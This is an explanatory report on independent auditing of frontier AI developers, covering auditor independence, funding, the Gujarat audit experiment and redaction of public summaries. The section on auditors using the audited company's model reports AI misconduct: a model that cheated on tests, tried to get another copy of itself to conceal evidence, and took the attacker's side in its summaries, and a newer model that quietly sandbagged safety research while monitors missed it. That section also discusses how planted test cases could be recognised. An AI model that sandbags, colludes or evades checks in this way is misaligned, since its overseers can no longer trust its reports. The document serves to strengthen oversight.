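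Companies may also want a say in who audits them. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible, but a company that could reject people without giving a reason could keep out the most demanding auditors. Publishing the number of rejections would reveal such a pattern without naming anyone.

Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team, who would read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If some information is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary. That would work only if the auditors had good reason to trust the system, which might well be a product of the company they were auditing.

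Auditors need their own security, because an auditor that works for several rival developers is an attractive target. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers evaluating the model can query it or read its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

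METR supports these habits with technical controls. Its computers run only approved software, most of its services accept logins only from approved devices, and it uses automated rules to detect unusual access to data. It tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing feedback from outside specialists.

Secrecy makes an audit's mistakes harder to catch. If only three people at METR can read a model's outputs, nobody else can notice when one of them misreads something. A second small group with the same clearance could check the most important findings, although each extra person adds some risk of a leak.

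Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn. METR tells its staff not to make sweeping remarks about what developers can or can't do, except in official communication, because listeners might infer something confidential. It also warns them against confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, since a few such denials would let a listener work out by elimination which models they do have. This is sound practice for a body that companies have to trust, but it means that outsiders can't learn from METR's staff which developers have refused it access.

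## Independence from the company being audited

METR's discretion makes companies more willing to give it access, and that access improves the audit. But an auditor that needs a company's trust has a reason not to upset the company, so readers need to know what the auditor stood to lose by reporting something bad.

An auditor can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. METR, for instance, takes no fee from developers but can examine only those that invite it. Checking each arrangement separately, such as payment or access, is more useful than asking whether an auditor is independent overall.

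### The parts of independence

When companies choose their own auditors, as they do under the White House Accord, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work. Companies can hire a firm that gave its last client a favorable audit, so this incentive exists even without bribery.

An auditor's independence depends on how much it is paid as well as who pays it. An auditor that gets 60% of its income from one developer might have to lay off staff if it lost that client, while one that gets 2% could afford the loss. Other business with the client also affects independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

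A company that can dismiss its auditor partway through an audit can pressure the auditor without ever threatening dismissal. A fixed term protects the auditor, as does the right to resign and publicly explain why.

Individual auditors may also have their own ties to the developer, such as shares in it, a spouse who works there or hopes of a job there. Koivula and Tlaie expect shares to be a particular problem in AI, because some assessors will be former employees of the developers, who often can't sell their shares for some time.

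Finally, an auditor may rely on the company for things that nobody counts as payment, such as records, computers and an invitation to return. According to METR, OpenAI raised the limit on the investigators' use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute during the Hugging Face investigation. This helped them review a huge quantity of transcripts, but a company could also choose to keep such a limit low.

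### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed several of the arrangements at once and measured the effects on both the audits and the pollution.

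Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification.

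Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

The study covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

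1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
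4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, and the results had no effect on their pay. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

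#### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded it, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system reduced this bunching but did not end it.

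| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The last row gives the share of readings auditors reported as compliant minus the share the back-checks found compliant. This difference fell by about 80%.

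In the second year in Gujarat, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new one. Their reports became much more truthful because their incentives changed, not because the auditors were more honest people. Arguments about AI evaluators often focus on the evaluators' character rather than their incentives.

#### What the factories did

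About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are.) Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system contributed to the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

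The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the improvement. They also had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they found one more than ten times the limit.

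The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, under several strong assumptions. They warn that the gains might fade after two years if, for example, the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

#### Which part worked

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But they did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

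They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still sell the factory a good report. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with back-checks. And if the regulator assigned auditors at random but at a fee below the cost of the work, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

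### What a voluntary AI audit lacks

AI developers can choose their auditors or decline to be audited, so voluntary audits do not meet the first condition of the Gujarat system, and they also lack its penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten factories in the study. Nobody can do that to an AI developer because of a voluntary audit. A truthful report may still embarrass the company, but the Gujarat factories that reduced their pollution were mainly those that faced more serious consequences.

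Even with those penalties, about three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the factories that polluted most under the old system were especially likely not to file. Randomly assigning auditors makes them report more honestly, but only on companies that submit to an audit.

The experiment also drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can currently examine a frontier AI developer in depth. If a company's auditor will come from a list of four, the company can try to stay on good terms with all of them.

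The accuracy bonus would be even harder to copy, because it requires a right answer. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same technology to measure the same pollutants in the same places. AI tests depend more on judgement. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task must take a human for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to fail at it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second team's result, an honest auditor who counted cheating differently from that team would lose it.

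Back-checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to borrow. A developer could preserve the exact model version and records that the auditor used, and a second team could repeat a random part of the audit a few weeks later. This would be weaker than the Gujarat system if companies still chose their auditors, but readers would at least learn which auditors were careless or lenient if the second team published its results.

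The study used yearly assignments, but Duflo and colleagues suggest longer ones where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The same seems to apply to AI developers, since even embedded evaluators need time to learn how a company works.

### Who pays the auditor

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, along with support from the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens.

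The tokens that developers supply to METR are worth less to it than cash, because it can't use them to pay salaries. But METR uses them for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, much of METR's work would become more expensive, including work unrelated to that developer.

AVERI also relies on donations but, unlike METR, accepts them from current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. It doesn't plan to conduct audits, so it has no client to please, but the standards it works on could affect how demanding audits are for its donors' employers.

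Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for fair market value because a healthy evaluation industry should pay its evaluators properly. Apollo refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, and accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also excludes employees with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

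Fees have an advantage over donations because fee income grows with the number of audits, while philanthropy may not keep up. Apollo's rules deal well with the crudest conflict of interest, payment for a good result. They can't remove the hope of another contract, because an auditor that gets the same fee whatever it finds still knows that the client might not hire it again after a harsh report.

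The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 is the closest to the Gujarat system. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That spending was then $19 billion to $100 billion a year per company, so each contribution would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the audit fees of large listed companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to meet minimum standards, rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

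| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Main pressure that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donations and free tokens (METR) | The company, by inviting it | Losing access and tokens |
| Fees from the auditee (Apollo Research) | The company | Losing the next contract |
| Pooled fund (proposed) | The fund | Companies leaving the fund |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | Bribes, which back-checks make riskier |

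A pooled fund seems the best of the models open to AI companies because it addresses both who chooses the assessors and who pays them. But a company unhappy with its assessors could stop contributing. A contract that committed each company for five years, whatever the assessors found, would make it much harder to leave over a bad report. The proposal would also rely on an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to start the fund.

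### The need for goodwill

A voluntary audit requires the developer's consent, however the auditor is funded. An auditor with a large endowment and no paying clients still can't examine a developer that refuses access, and a company that disliked the last report might not invite the auditor back.

METR says that in the spring pilot, its need for good relations with developers affected both the terms it offered and what it wrote. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

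Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary editing. But if the auditor keeps flattering claims that are just as weak, the report favours the company even though every sentence in it is true. Readers can't check for this from the published version. An auditor could reduce the risk by asking a colleague who has no dealings with the company to apply the same standard to flattering and unflattering claims.

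One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring. It is less clearly true today, because the accord's signatories now need an outside auditor, and this gives a respected auditor more room to insist on terms. But a company that found METR too demanding could still hire a more lenient auditor.

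### Personal ties and effective altruism

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI threatens humanity's survival.

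In the closest personal tie that Curi reports, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

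METR's point about timing largely answers the objection to the August report, but it wouldn't answer an objection to a later investigation of OpenAI by the same person. Accountants would normally keep someone off an audit if their spouse sat on the client's board. In its own policy, METR commits to mitigating such conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain.

Having a friend or spouse at a company might make an auditor too lenient, but the complaint about effective altruism is that believing AI could end humanity might make one too harsh. METR has not been consistently harsh, since it agreed with Anthropic that the risks in two of its reports were low. A shared belief can still affect how a team interprets ambiguous evidence without the team noticing. The best remedy is to fix the criteria in advance and have a second team with different views repeat part of the work. Excluding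 everyone who worries about AI would remove many of the people who know most about how it could go wrong.

Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would be impractical. A cooling-off period is narrower. It might bar a former Anthropic employee from assessing Anthropic for two years, and bar an assessor from joining a company soon after auditing it. The second restriction is probably more important, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. Both restrictions would burden small organisations, and a young researcher might reasonably want extra pay for giving up the best-paid jobs in the field.

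Elon Musk has suggested that rival American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have no reason to be lenient, but they could gain from exaggerating each other's faults, and few companies would show a competitor their secrets.

### Who oversees the auditors

Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they answer to politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the American government's AI testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. This doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result, but the White House negotiated the accord with the companies whose models CAISSI tests, and would look bad if one of those models failed. If CAISSI has to brief the White House on a test, it should do so in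 writing, so that others can later see who knew what and when.

No body oversees private auditors of AI. In American financial auditing, a 2002 law created a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The accord creates no similar body. Desai, writing as Schellman's chief executive, pointed out that it doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and independent review of auditors' work. She also questions whether a firm can be objective about safety controls that it helped to design.

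In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor also asks for rules. The auditor argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both writers come from firms that could profit from such rules, since accreditation tends to favour established firms and keep out new ones. Their argument about undercutting is still good. In Gujarat, an auditor who skipped the measurements could charge little more than half what the work cost an honest competitor. But established firms could write rules that suit themselves. For example, a requirement of ten years' experience in cybersecurity audits would admit many firms that have never examined a frontier model and exclude most of the specialists who have. Desai herself accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically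 qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

Accreditation is also a weak safeguard on its own. The old Gujarat system had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of decertification, yet its auditors falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as compliant. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and gave most of them only a cursory review. A body that oversees AI auditors would have to repeat some of their work, as the back-checkers did, as well as inspect their qualifications.

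### When the auditor uses the auditee's model

The Hugging Face investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do much of their reading. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could not check all of it.

One problem METR describes is that the agents made plain mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

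The second problem was bias, as GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

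METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. It noticed no cases of lying but was not confident that it would have detected one. It had some reason to worry, because in its June evaluation it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

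In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap, so the finding doesn't discredit the August investigation. But it does make it riskier for later auditors to use a company's model to read transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. This is a kind of safety research, and a model that quietly did it badly could make the company look safer than it is, even if nobody there wanted that.

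The investigators still had good reasons to use OpenAI's model. They could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and a developer is unlikely to let its unreleased models' reasoning go to a competitor's servers. An auditor in this position could run an open-weight model from another developer on the audited company's premises, so that no transcript would leave the building. Even a weaker model would be useful as a check, because people could read the passages where the two models disagreed.

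The auditor could also plant transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones. If the analysis model reported 40 of 50 planted cases, it probably missed about one in five similar cases in the real transcripts. This test would reveal carelessness and bias, but a deceptive model might recognise the planted transcripts and analyse only those honestly. This is a realistic concern because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. For the most important conclusions, people should also read some randomly chosen transcripts from beginning to end, even though this is slow.

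## The public summary and the right to redact

Most people who rely on an audit see only a public summary of a few pages, not the evidence behind it, and the company has often redacted parts of that summary. Even an independent auditor with excellent access can leave these readers badly informed if the summary omits something they need or the company can redact whatever it likes.

### What a public summary has to contain

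Suppose an auditor has examined how an AI company monitors its own agents, and publishes this:

> We examined whether the company's staff reviewed every serious alert from its agent-monitoring system within 24 hours, as the company promises in its safety policy. We covered alerts from 1 April to 30 June 2026, from all internal agents except those used in chip design, which the company asked us to leave out. We interviewed seven employees, drew 300 alerts at random from the company's log, and planted 20 of our own. In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, staff met the 24-hour limit on weekdays. They missed it for 9 of the 61 weekend alerts in our sample. We could not establish whether the log was complete. The company paid us a fixed fee, and one member of our team worked there until 2024. The company removed the system's detection rules from this summary. We have read them, and they do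 not affect our conclusion.

The example is invented, but a real summary could be almost as short. The scope and dates show that the result doesn't cover the chip-design agents or August. The criteria let a reader object that 24 hours is too slow, even if the company keeps its promise. The description of access matters because 300 alerts drawn at random are much better evidence than 300 chosen by the company. Readers can tell from the level of assurance how hard the auditor tried to prove the company wrong.

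The summary has two reservations. The auditor found that staff were late with about 15% of weekend alerts, and could not determine whether the log was complete. Separating faults from open questions helps because the company can fix the weekend problem by hiring people, but somebody still has to investigate the log.

The last three sentences cover conflicts of interest and what the company withheld. A company's press office would probably leave them out, along with the weekend figures, and announce that independent auditors had confirmed its 24-hour reviews. The auditor should therefore write and publish the summary itself. The contract could also forbid the company from quoting the conclusion without the exceptions.

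### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Accountants have long produced two documents from one examination. A company that handles other companies' data, such as a payroll service, can hire an accounting firm to examine its controls over security and, optionally, over matters such as privacy. The firm uses criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It sets out the full results in a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report and can also issue a SOC 3 report for the public. A Type 2 SOC 2 report, the more thorough kind, covers how the controls worked over several months.

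| | SOC 2, Type 2 | SOC 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor's opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Managers' own statement about the controls | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the system | Detailed | Brief |
| Each control, the auditor's test of it and the result | Yes | No |
| Readers | Customers and others who know enough to interpret it, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone |

The public summary, called a SOC 3 report, leaves out the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day, and the auditor checks 25 departures and finds two accounts still open a week later. If other controls would have stopped anyone from misusing those accounts, the auditor can still give a clean opinion. A customer with the full SOC 2 report can see the two late closures and decide whether they matter, but someone with only the SOC 3 report sees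 the clean opinion and has no reason to ask about late closures.

SOC reporting has an advantage over AI audits because the accounting profession decided in advance what each document contains. A company can decline to publish a SOC 3 report, but it can't choose which of the auditor's findings to leave out. Readers can also look up the criteria, and they know that the firm is licensed and that other accountants review its work. AI auditors have no such system of criteria, licensing and peer review, so readers would learn much less from an equally brief summary of an AI audit.

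### Four powers over a draft

A contract can let a company correct facts in an auditor's draft, redact information, approve publication or prevent it. Companies and journalists often call all of these "review", but they have very different effects.

**Correcting facts** is mostly useful. The company points out an error, and the auditor decides whether to change the text. But the company may also improve its own documents in response to a criticism, and the criticism may then disappear. METR handled this well in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that readers refer to the original.

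A company with a right to redact can remove certain information but can't rewrite the rest. How much the right matters depends on what it covers and whether the auditor can tell readers that the company used it.

If the company must approve publication, it can delay the report by replying slowly, without objecting to anything. A report published in December about a model released in March is of little use. The parties can avoid this by setting a deadline after which silence counts as consent.

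A company that can prevent publication of an audit can suppress a bad result completely. This also makes other companies' good results less credible, because readers know they see only the audits that companies allowed to be published.

春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic's current arrangement with METR gives it no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require redaction of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

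Giving up the veto is a real concession, but a company with a broad right to redact can still withhold much of what a veto would have blocked. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research that autumn, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. An evaluator with nearly an employee's access learns almost everything from non-public sources, so the company could remove nearly all of the evidence and leave only the conclusion.

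### The negotiations over publication

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were worried about their trade secrets.

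The companies also worried that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

An evaluator may not follow up a suspicion while the developer is watching, and employees may not speak candidly in front of a colleague who could report them. The restriction on working for two developers is more reasonable if it applies to individuals. Few organisations can do this work, so applying the restriction to whole organisations would quickly leave none available and prevent any of them from comparing developers. METR has since agreed to work inside OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so the companies evidently did not insist on restricting METR as a whole.

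A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The two sides then argue, and the company redacts. This problem would remain even if both sides acted in good faith. For example, the speed at which a company improves its models is a trade secret, but it also affects how much time everyone else has to prepare.

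The sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, but their account is compatible with the public pledges. A company can leave an evaluator's findings unchanged, as Amodei promised, while removing the evidence for them, which is roughly what Anthropic did three weeks later.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

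METR called its access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what that access included: measurements from several stages of training, scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

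METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

#### What readers can check

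The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or because its models might be less tuned to the tests than other developers'.

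A careful reader of this evidence alone could therefore believe that progress had hardly accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR settled on "around twice" partly because of evidence that readers can't see.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other factors together would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible. The public evidence on the other possible causes is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

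#### What Anthropic removed

METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The accounts by Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz give a fair picture of the division:

| METR could publish | Anthropic withheld |
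| --- | --- |
| Its overall conclusions and how unsure it was | Key intermediate measures |
| The trend in test scores, including those of internal models | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Its rough estimate of AI's share in the speed-up | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| Some remarks by staff and the results of informal polls | Details of forecasts |

Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. A bottleneck is anything that could hold research back even if AI made the rest of it much faster, such as a shortage of computers for experiments.

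The missing material on bottlenecks is probably the greatest loss to readers. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This claim is much more important than the doubling itself because it concerns what happens next year, and experts disagree most about claims of this kind. Other researchers could roughly check the doubling against public test scores, but they have almost no way to test METR's view of bottlenecks inside one company.

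Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Cancelling a check hides more than redacting its result, because even the auditor never learns what the result would have been. Readers know about this check only because METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped it.

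METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Apart from the missing evidence, METR's report contains most of what a public summary needs, including dates, access, doubts and conflicts of interest. It mainly lacks criteria, because METR set out to answer a question rather than judge a claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, fills this gap by judging what Anthropic had written about the same subject in August.

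### Testing the case for redaction

In October, Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish evidence and their reasoned conclusions.

The argument that disclosure could help malicious actors is strong when a specific detail is dangerous. If a monitoring system ignores commands below a certain length, publishing that length would show attackers how to evade it. The auditor can remove the number and still report that the system has a weakness and how serious it is, so an ordinary reader loses very little.

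The argument from commercial sensitivity is also legitimate, but it concerns the company's interests. A developer that has spent a year finding a better training method shouldn't have to give it away in order to be audited. If companies thought they would have to, fewer would volunteer.

Anthropic mainly gave a different reason in November. It said that it had cut confidential details because they might help competing developers move faster. This is partly an argument about safety, since Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. It depends on four premises:

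1. Other developers don't already know the information.
2. They could use it to go faster.
3. The public would be worse off if they did.
4. Nothing milder than removing the information would prevent this.

The first premise is plausible but hard to check from outside. Other leading developers run similar research and hire one another's staff, so they may know a lot about what slows that research down.

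Publishing some of the withheld items would probably help competitors, but for others this is doubtful. A detailed account of how Anthropic got round a bottleneck could save a competitor months of work. A single figure for Anthropic's algorithmic progress would mostly let competitors see how far ahead or behind they are, and METR has already published that AI seems to be speeding up Anthropic's work considerably.

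The third premise is reasonable for anyone who shares Amodei's worry about the pace, but withholding the evidence also has a disadvantage for the public. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, mentioned that Amodei had proposed laws that include a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Legislators considering such a limit would want to know how fast the improvement is and what might slow it, which is largely the information Anthropic removed.

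The redactions protect the public if the safety argument is right, but they also protect Anthropic's commercial position whether or not it is. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared. This doesn't make the safety argument insincere, but a company with no interest in safety could make the same argument and remove the same passages.

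The fourth premise is the weakest. Secrets in this field lose their value quickly, so a company could agree to release most redacted passages after six or twelve months. It could also replace an exact figure with a range, or let a second expert, independent of the auditor, read the withheld evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion. A company should remove a passage permanently only if none of these options would work.

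Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions, saying that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. White's letter makes the same admission and calls the matter "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

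White was declining a request for the unredacted text from Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. Byrne (2026) answered the same day that he could see the case for not publishing the material, but that it could still be given to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His reasoning is sound, because all four premises concern what competitors could do with the information, and competitors would not receive it. To refuse him, Anthropic would need another argument, perhaps that the committee might leak the text.

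### What a redaction statement can tell a reader

Without a redaction statement, readers can't tell whether an auditor had weak evidence or had strong evidence that the company removed. Under the November agreement, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

Auditors using this format can report very different amounts of missing evidence. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers who trusted METR could then treat the published evidence as nearly complete. In November they learned that most of the best evidence was missing, so they had to choose between accepting METR's judgement and relying on the test scores alone. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that its full case was stronger than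 the part it could publish.

An auditor can also judge whether the redactions were justified. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions on four criteria, including scope. This is more useful to readers than a list of what is missing, because someone outside the company has checked its stated reasons.

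Even with a candid statement, readers cannot weigh the missing evidence. METR considered much of what Anthropic redacted open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Some redactions were also hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

A redaction statement also covers only material removed from a text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, notes that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comments on. Yet Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of its models' research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

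A company that writes with publication in mind can omit its confidential evidence, leaving nothing to redact. A reader who saw only "no redactions" might then conclude that all the evidence was there. It would be better if the auditor stated how much of the evidence behind each main conclusion is public, regardless of whether the rest was redacted or the company never included it.

The developer may also have refused to give the auditor some evidence, or the auditor may not have known it existed. Transluce's plan to publish what it requested from OpenAI and what OpenAI refused would reveal any refusals, but not evidence that Transluce didn't know about.

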